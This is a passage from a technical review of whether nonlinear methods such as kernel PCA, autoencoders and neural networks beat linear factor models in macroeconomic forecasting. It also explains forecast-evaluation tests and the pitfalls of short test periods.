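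Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that linear factors remain the best regularisation and advise forecasters to compress the panel with PCA, then feed the factors into a nonlinear function. Their evidence favours PCA over penalised regressions on the whole panel, but they did not compare it with kernel PCA or an autoencoder. In Giovannelli's older experiment, by contrast, kernel factors helped and a nonlinear equation did not.

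Checks using boosted trees, feed-forward neural networks, and quarterly US data supported the main finding. Nonlinearity had a smaller effect in a large Canadian panel.

### Uncertain times and recessions

In the study, the gain from nonlinearity also depended on economic conditions. At horizons of nine months or more, and with other conditions at their average, nonlinearity added 13 points of R² to models with factors. Each standard deviation of extra macroeconomic uncertainty added another 35 points. Tighter financial conditions and falling house prices also increased the gain.

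The estimate for uncertainty is too large to take literally. It implies that nonlinear models forecast worse than linear ones whenever uncertainty is more than about 0.4 standard deviations below its average. A single month's R² can fall far below zero, so a few very bad linear forecasts may account for much of the slope. The estimate is also unstable. Over the last twenty years of the test, it was below 10 points in models with and without factors, while the estimate for financial conditions was 20.

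The nonlinear models had a larger advantage in expansions than in recessions, although one would expect the opposite. In recession months, the relative error for industrial production twelve months ahead was 0.796 with linear ridge on factors and 0.793 with the kernel. The kernel's 8% advantage over the whole period therefore came almost entirely from other months. At 24 months, the linear model did much better in recessions, with a relative error of 0.702 against the kernel's 0.848.

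The two results are consistent because the study measures uncertainty at the time of the forecast but classifies recessions by the month being forecast. For example, a forecast made in late 2008 for late 2009 started from extreme uncertainty but was for a month after the recession had ended. A linear forecast moves in proportion to the extreme factor values of 2008, while a kernel or forest forecast stays within or near the range of past outcomes.

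That explanation again raises the question of damping, because both nonlinear methods in the main comparison limit extreme forecasts, unlike their linear competitors. This protection counts as a gain from nonlinearity in the comparison, although capping the factors in a linear equation might provide some of it. Neural networks need not be bounded in this way, so their similar results slightly reduce this concern.

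### A network that can choose to be linear

Chi and colleagues designed a network that includes a linear model as a special case. Its neurons use the leaky ReLU, and the tuning procedure chooses a slope of 0, 0.5 or 1 for negative inputs. With a slope of 1, the whole network is linear. The procedure also chooses zero, one or two hidden layers, a width of two, four or eight neurons, and the strength of a ridge penalty on the weights.

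The inputs were 130 monthly series, and the main target was the change in US unemployment one month ahead. Instead of the mean, the network forecasts quantiles, such as the value that the change should exceed only 5% of the time. For the quantile τ, an outcome y and a forecast q, the loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,0).$$

At the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for an outcome one unit above the forecast and 0.05 for an outcome one unit below it. The forecast therefore has to be high enough that outcomes rarely exceed it.

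Layers, neurons and penalties all affect how closely a model follows its training data, so Chi and colleagues summarise them in one complexity index:

$$r=\frac{\text{variance of the model's fitted values}}{\text{variance of the fitted values without a penalty}}.$$

They calculate the variances on the data before 1980. The index runs from 0, where the forecast never changes, to 1, where the model is unconstrained. For each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they take the combination of settings whose index is closest. They use the forecasts for 1980 to 1999 to choose among these models, then test on 2000 to 2024, keeping the settings fixed and re-estimating the weights every month.

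The next table shows losses in the test period relative to the constant forecast.

| Complexity | 95th percentile, network | 95th percentile, linear | Median, network | Median, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

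At complexity 0.2, the network cut the loss at the 95th percentile by 27.5 from a base of 95.6, and the linear version cut it by 27.0. Each reduction has a standard error of about 12. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the panel and the penalty. Without a penalty, both models did worse than a constant forecast at all seven quantiles, and the network did far worse than the linear version at the median.

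Comparing the models at the same complexity favors the network. On the 1980–1999 data, a forecaster would have chosen 0.1 for the network and 0.2 for the linear model at the 95th percentile, with test losses of 0.83 and 0.72 respectively.

Even the largest network, with two layers of eight neurons, has only about 1,100 parameters, so the result does not rule out gains from larger networks. The one-month horizon also limits what the study can show. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found no gain from a kernel for unemployment one month ahead, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Chi and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear forecasts were also nearly identical one year ahead, but they show this only in charts, where an error reduction of 5% or 10% could be hard to see.

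The studies differ on the loss function. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that replacing squared errors with a loss less sensitive to extremes usually made forecasts worse, mostly in recessions, but their test ended in 2017. Chi and colleagues found that forecasts trained on squared errors became erratic after the outbreak of COVID-19, while those trained on the quantile loss stayed plausible. One enormous outlier can reverse a conclusion about loss functions without changing how much nonlinearity helps.

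### Neural networks for inflation

The next table gives root mean squared errors for Paranhos's inflation networks, relative to an autoregression with one lag, from August 2006 to October 2019. The inflation data are the consumer price index and nine of its components.

| Model | Inputs | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model | Other series | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
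| Feed-forward network | Inflation data | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Feed-forward network | Other series | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | Other series | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | All series | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| LSTM and feed-forward combined | All series | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Two years ahead, a network that used only inflation data was as accurate as the LSTM that used all the data. As in the kernel results, most of the long-horizon gain did not require compressing the panel.

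The comparison also doesn't isolate nonlinearity. Each network forecast is the average of 1,400 training runs from different starting weights, and for most designs, most single runs were significantly less accurate than the averaged forecast. Paranhos also observes that the factor model reacted strongly to data from the financial crisis, while the networks gave much smoother forecasts two years ahead. The comparison doesn't include a heavily penalised linear model, which would also give smooth forecasts.

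In 2023 she revised the paper as *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which also compares the networks with other machine learning models. There she judges their performance less favourably, as "competitive, but not outstanding". The LSTM still did well at long horizons and in periods of high uncertainty, which also favoured kernels and forests.

Other recent work on inflation is similarly mixed. Almosova and Andresen (2023), in *Nonlinear inflation forecasting with recurrent neural networks*, forecast monthly US inflation from its own past values and found that an LSTM slightly outperformed an autoregression and an ordinary neural network. *Professional Forecasters vs. Shallow Neural Network Ensembles* (2025) is more favorable and recommends groups of small recurrent networks as a more robust alternative to standard econometric methods. However, averaging a group of networks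 reduces the variance from training, so better forecasts from the group do not by themselves show that nonlinearity helps.

### Why the studies disagree

Five studies compare a nonlinear model with a closely matched linear one. They use different error measures, so the gains they report are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What is nonlinear | Horizon | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterkate and colleagues | Link from panel to target | 1–12 months | About 2% (mean squared error) |
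| Chi and colleagues | Link from panel to target | 1 month | Under 1% (95th percentile loss, complexity 0.2) |
| Luo, Paige and Griffin | Compression into factors | 1–4 quarters | 0.2–2.7% (mean absolute error, drifting coefficients) |
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | Link from factors to target | 12 months | 8% and 12% (root mean squared error, two targets) |
| Clark and colleagues | A few functions added to a linear model | 4–12 quarters | About 10% (energy score) |

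The two largest gains occur at horizons of a year or more, with models that limit the nonlinear part to a few inputs or a few functions. The only one of the five papers that uses a nonlinear compression step found a small gain.

Forecast horizon is the explanation with the most evidence. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, Kutateladze, and Paranhos all varied the horizon while keeping their methods fixed, and all found larger gains at longer horizons. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Chi and colleagues. The main exception is the inflation autoencoder of Hauzenberger and colleagues, whose advantage over linear components was largest one month ahead.

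Whether nonlinearity appears to help also depends on the strength of the linear benchmark. Exterkate and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel with two such benchmarks and found that it usually beat ridge regression but lost to linear factors in most comparisons.

The sharpest conflict concerns squares. Adding them to the panel made forecasts much worse in Kutateladze's test, while squared components gave Hauzenberger and colleagues their best forecasts one quarter ahead. The two tests differed in almost everything:

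| | Kutateladze | Hauzenberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to PCA | Series and their squares | Squares only |
| Targets | Eight, including consumer prices | Change in inflation |
| Horizons | 1–24 months | 1 and 3 months |
| Estimation window | 96–119 months | 240 months |
| Second step | Least squares | Regression with shrinkage priors |
| Kernel compares | Months | Series |
| Test period | 1970 to April 2020 | 2002 to 2019 |

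The choice of target cannot alone explain the conflict, because squares also failed for consumer prices in Kutateladze's test. A longer window and shrinkage are more promising explanations. Suppose neither a series nor its square helps to predict the target, the noise variance is 1 and months are independent. In a crisis month, the series is 4.5 standard deviations from its mean and its square is 13.6 standard deviations from its own mean. Least squares on 96 months gives the coefficient on each standardised predictor a variance of 1/96, and the forecast multiplies the coefficient's error by the predictor's value. In the crisis month, this adds 0.21 to the expected squared error for the series and 1.93 for its square. With 240 months and a penalty that halves the coefficient, the square adds only 0.19.

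Exterkate and colleagues partly test the shrinkage explanation. With a ridge penalty, their quadratic kernel did about as well as a linear one in a window about as short as Kutateladze's. Hauzenberger and colleagues cite another favourable result for squares from Bai and Ng, who forecast inflation more accurately by combining squares with a preliminary selection of useful predictors, which restrains the model as shrinkage does.

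Nobody has yet tested window length in the same way. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues let their training sample grow from 240 to almost 700 months, partly to help the flexible models, and left rolling windows to other work. A direct test would use Kutateladze's squared terms in a regression with shrinkage priors, first on 120 months and then on 240.

Kernel type explains less of the difference in results than it appears to. Neither kernels over months nor kernels over series improved on linear components one month ahead. Kernels over months did improve on them at horizons of six months or more, but the inflation study did not cover those horizons, and nobody has compared both kinds of kernel there on the same data.

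The share of crisis months does not match the pattern of results either. By National Bureau of Economic Research dates, recessions make up about 14% of the test months in Kutateladze, 12% in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 9% in Chi and colleagues, and 8% in Hauzenberger and colleagues. If squares helped mainly in crises, they should have done best in Kutateladze's test, where they failed. Crises can still decide a comparison, because a badly estimated coefficient causes the largest forecast errors when its predictor is extreme. More crisis months therefore favour the method that restrains its coefficients more strongly, whether or not it is linear.

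## How far short test periods can settle the comparison

A short series weakens the training and testing of a forecasting method, because both use the same history. With 456 months of data and a 240-month training window, 216 months remain for testing, and a longer window would leave fewer.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Kutateladze and Hauzenberger and colleagues both judge their gains with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Let $e_{1,t}$ be the linear method's forecast error in month t and $e_{2,t}$ the nonlinear method's. The loss difference $d_t=e_{1,t}^2-e_{2,t}^2$ is positive when the nonlinear forecast was closer. With P test months and a horizon of h months, the statistic is

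$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/P}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average loss difference and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the estimated covariance between loss differences k months apart. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose, as in the earlier validation example, that forecast errors have a variance of 1 and the two forecasts typically differ by 0.25. The monthly loss difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The table shows how large a gain must be to be statistically significant.

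| Test | Independent periods | Smallest significant cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 604 months, forecasts one month ahead | 604 | 4% |
| 216 months, forecasts one month ahead | 216 | 7% |
| 604 months, forecasts of growth over two years | 25 | 20% |

A method whose true gain equals the threshold would still miss it half the time.

The last row has only 25 independent periods because forecasts made in neighbouring months share 23 of their 24 months. If the errors are sums of independent monthly shocks and the gap between the two forecasts changes slowly, the average loss difference has 24 times the variance it would have with independent months. Dividing 604 by 24 gives about 25.

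For Kutateladze, 25 is the pessimistic end of the range, because he defines the target as the value of the series at t + h, not as growth over the whole period, so his errors may be less correlated. But if 25 is right, only one of the sigmoid kernel's eight gains at 24 months would reach the threshold, the 20% gain for the federal funds rate. The average gain was about 10%. Kernel factors look best at long horizons, where the test data provide the least information.

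The formula also becomes unreliable there. It needs 23 estimated covariances for a two-year forecast, and their sum need not be positive. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative in samples of realistic size, which leaves no statistic to report. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies a standard small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by

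$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution. The factor is 0.96 for 604 months and a two-year horizon, but 0.81 for 60 months and a one-year horizon.

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that as the loss differences become more persistent, the test first loses its ability to detect real differences and then starts to detect differences that do not exist. Crude benchmarks often have persistent errors, so a good forecast's advantage can be harder to establish against a poor benchmark than against a decent one. In their example, the test found no significant difference between a simple autoregression for euro area inflation and a constant forecast of 2%, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. One partial remedy is to allow for the uncertainty in the variance estimate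 itself. If that estimate averages four frequencies of the data, for instance, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.31.

### When one model contains the other

Linear factors are a limiting case of kernel factors, and an autoregression is a factor forecasting equation with the factor coefficients set to zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show that the larger model starts such a comparison at a disadvantage. If its extra terms are useless, their true coefficients are zero but their estimates are not, and the resulting noise raises its error. With $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ as the forecasts of the smaller and larger models,

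$$e_1^2-e_2^2=-2e_1(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2.$$

When the extra terms are useless, the first part averages about zero, so the difference is negative on average. Clark and West add the squared gap between the forecasts back and test whether the average of

$$f_t=e_{1,t}^2-\left[e_{2,t}^2-(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\right]$$

is above zero. They simulated 48 settings in which the extra terms were useless. At the 10% level, the unadjusted test typically favoured the larger model less than 1% of the time, and the adjusted test about 8% of the time.

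If the same reasoning holds for kernels, Kutateladze's unadjusted tests were too strict on them. But Clark and West worked with least squares and relied on critical values computed for at most 20 extra coefficients. They warn that some of their results may not apply to nonlinear models.

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) test whether the larger model forecasts better with coefficients estimated from a window of a given length, so estimation noise counts against it. Clark and West instead test whether it would forecast better if both models had their true coefficients.

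The Clark–West and Giacomini–White hypotheses can lead to different answers. Suppose a nonlinear term explains 1% of the target's variance and requires three extra coefficients. With the true coefficients, it lowers the mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.99. With coefficients estimated from 120 independent months, the error is about 0.99 × (1 + 3/120), or 1.015, so the linear forecast is better. The term improves the forecast only when more than about 300 months are available for estimation. An economist who wants to know whether the economy is nonlinear needs to test the Clark–West hypothesis, while a forecaster choosing a method for next month needs to test the Giacomini–White one.

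Giacomini and White's approach allows Bayesian and nonparametric estimation and suits rolling windows, which Kutateladze used, as did Hauzenberger and colleagues. The significant results in both studies can therefore naturally be read as applying to a method trained on about 100 or 240 months. When Giacomini and White applied their test to Stock and Watson's data, they could not distinguish diffusion index forecasts of four price indexes from those of an autoregression. Stock and Watson had reported that the diffusion index forecasts had a 28% lower mean squared error for consumer prices a year ahead.

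*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) uses simulations to show how much data this test needs. Each month stays in a rolling window of R months for R forecasts, so the loss differences are correlated up to R − 1 months apart even at a one-month horizon. In small samples and at long horizons, the test wrongly detected a difference up to 20% of the time, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. It generally detected real differences less than 20% of the time unless there were 1,000 test periods.

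McCracken also proved that the test fails when the forecaster estimates the model only once, as Fen and Undavia did with their recurrent network. A longer test period then measures more precisely how good that one set of estimates happened to be.

Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter hypothesis, that nothing known today helps predict which forecast will be closer. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that this hypothesis cannot hold with rolling windows, so rejecting it doesn't necessarily mean that one method is better.

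### One hundred and fifty comparisons

The one-month table of Hauzenberger and colleagues compares 150 sets of point forecasts with the autoregression. If none were truly better or worse, about 15 would still differ significantly at the 10% level, with roughly half of them appearing better. In the table, 42 differ significantly, 27 of them better than the autoregression and 15 worse. Autoencoders produced 23 of the 27, and 16 of those are significant at the 1% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance among all 150.

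That is far more than chance would produce if the comparisons were independent, but they are not. They share a target, a benchmark and the same 216 months, so one unusual episode can make dozens of them significant at once. They also do not test whether nonlinearity improves forecasts, because the benchmark is an autoregression rather than linear factors. Linear components beat the autoregression significantly in 11 of their 12 versions at the one-quarter horizon.

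Ordinary significance thresholds are misleading when applied to the best method in a large table. If 150 methods were exactly as good as the benchmark and their results were independent, the best would typically have a test statistic of 2.6, and one time in ten it would exceed 3.2. If the methods were so similar that they amounted to ten independent ones, these figures would be 1.5 and 2.3.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the null hypothesis that even the best method is no better than the benchmark, using a rejection threshold suited to the data.

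1. Calculate each method's average gain over the benchmark and record the largest.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive test months at random, with replacement, until they fill a new test period. Use the same blocks for every method.
3. Subtract each method's original average gain, so that no method has a true advantage in the artificial data, and record the largest gain again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that exceed the real one.

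Drawing blocks of consecutive months preserves the correlation between months, and using the same blocks for every method preserves the correlation between methods. However, adding very poor methods to the list can raise the threshold for significance. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem by dividing each gain by its standard error and limiting the influence of clearly inferior methods.

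The model confidence set, which Hansen developed with Asger Lunde and James Nason, needs no benchmark. It starts with all methods, tests whether they are equally accurate, removes the worst if the test rejects, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the final set contains the best method with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A short test period usually leaves many methods in the set, including linear ones, because there is too little data to distinguish their accuracy.

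Comparing many nested models also requires an adjustment for estimation noise. Hubrich and West, in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, apply the Clark–West correction to each model and then test the largest statistic. The numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic can both shrink towards zero when two models are nearly the same, so Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to both. None of these methods can correct for models that a researcher tried and left out.

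### One recession and one pandemic

The test period from 2002 to 2019 contains 18 months of recession, all from one event that began with a housing and banking crisis. A method may have done well because it handles recessions, because it handles credit crises, or because it happened to suit 2008, and one recession is not enough to tell which.

A method with no real advantage in recessions would still beat the other method in any one recession about half the time, but it would win in five out of five only 3% of the time. Kutateladze's test period includes eight recessions, enough for such a count, but he reports only averages over all months.

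*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for forecasts of rare extremes, such as the rate that inflation should fall below only 1% of the time. In this result, the number of misses, or outcomes beyond the forecast, replaces the sample size. In 60 independent months, there is a 55% chance of no miss at all. Without misses, the less cautious forecast has the lower loss every month, so it comes out significantly better in the Diebold–Mariano test even if it is not actually better. Similarly, a test period without a recession can favour a method that does slightly better in calm months but far worse in recessions.

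The pandemic creates the opposite problem, because one month can outweigh all the others. Suppose a linear method has an average squared error of 1 in 239 ordinary months and a nonlinear method has 1.05. In April 2020, the linear forecast misses by 20 and the nonlinear one by 17. Over all 240 months, the nonlinear method's relative mean squared error is about 0.85, which hides the fact that it was 5% worse in ordinary months. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is only about 0.9, because April 2020 also inflates the standard error of the average difference in squared errors.

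Short periods can also produce sizeable correlations by chance. Hauzenberger and colleagues report that their factors were more strongly correlated with inflation in 2020 than in normal times, with average absolute correlations between 0.09 and 0.37. If those figures cover the same eight months as their pandemic forecasts, they are not evidence of a link, because two unrelated series of eight independent monthly values have an average absolute correlation of about 0.31.

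### Reading a cumulative error plot

A plot of the running total of $d_t$ shows when a method gained or lost ground. The line rises when the nonlinear method is more accurate and falls when it is less accurate, so the slope matters more than the height. A line that ends at 15 after 216 months could reflect a steady gain of 0.07 a month, or a single month in which the linear forecast missed by 4 and the nonlinear one by 1.

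Even when two methods are equally accurate, the line can drift enough to look like a trend. With a monthly standard deviation of 0.5, its final value after 216 months has a standard deviation of about 7, so anything within 14 of zero is unremarkable. Hauzenberger and colleagues' pandemic plot begins at the score each model had built up since 2002, so a line high above zero in August 2020 may reflect only gains made before the pandemic. The pandemic's effect is the change from January 2020 onwards.

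Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi turned this kind of inspection into a fluctuation test, which calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic over a moving window within the test period and compares its largest value with a stricter threshold. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the ordinary test may detect no difference if one method is better in the first half and the other in the second. The fluctuation test can detect this change, but only if each window contains enough months. When the window covers a tenth of the period, about 22 months out of 216, the test finds too many false differences.

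### Revised data, random starts and unpublished failures

A test on revised data gives every method information that no forecaster had at the time. Hauzenberger and colleagues avoided this by using the data as published at each date, but Kutateladze used a single 2020 version of FRED-MD, and Chi and colleagues say that they ignore revisions. Linear and nonlinear methods both get this advantage, so it biases the comparison only if one of them gains more from it.

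Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, measured the effect for US inflation. They trained four traditional and four machine learning models on both kinds of data and forecast 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The differences in accuracy were small, and only one of the 36 comparisons was significant at the 10% level, fewer than expected by chance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because their 204 twelve-month forecasts span only 17 separate years and their models used nine predictors rather than a hundred.

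Using original rather than revised data changed the models more than it changed their accuracy. A random forest relied heavily on the price index for personal consumption when trained on revised data, but hardly at all when trained on the original figures. This difference may be partly an artefact. The study reports revisions of up to 11 percentage points to annual inflation in that index, which are implausibly large and could result from a change in the index's base year between versions.

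Random starting weights add uncertainty that the Diebold–Mariano test does not account for, because it takes the forecasts as given. Suppose a network is on average exactly as accurate as linear factors, but its relative error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. A researcher who trains it ten times and reports the best run would typically report a relative error of about 0.95. Kutateladze similarly warns that trying out autoencoder designs can lead to overfitting that nobody notices. Kernel PCA has no random start, and Kutateladze published the script that produces his results.

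Researchers are also more likely to write up successes, and journals are more likely to publish them. If twenty teams each tested a useless method at the 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got a significant result. This selection also exaggerates real gains. In the 216-month example, a method with a true gain of 3% would reach significance about one time in seven, and only when chance raised its measured gain to 7% or more, so the published gain would be more than twice the true one.

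Economists adopted out-of-sample tests partly to guard against this kind of searching. The tests become less effective at this as more studies reuse the same US months, because the designers of each new method know which earlier ones did well in 2008. Data from other countries, or from months after publication, provide a fresher test.

### What a convincing comparison should report

At a minimum, a study that claims a gain from nonlinear factors should report:

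- the error of a linear method with the same series, window, lags, penalty and tuning, alongside an autoregression and the historical average;
- every kernel, network design and number of factors the researchers tried, and how they chose among them using earlier data only;
- a standard error for each gain that allows for overlap, with the number of non-overlapping periods in the test;
- whether the hypothesis concerns the true model or forecasts from a window of the stated length;
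- a joint test or model confidence set covering all the methods, not only the winner;
- a cumulative error plot, with separate results for each recession and for the sample without 2020;
- results from data as published at each forecast date, or a clear statement that the study used revised data;
- for neural networks, the spread of errors over at least twenty random starts;
- the code and the individual forecasts, so that others can run the tests the study left out.
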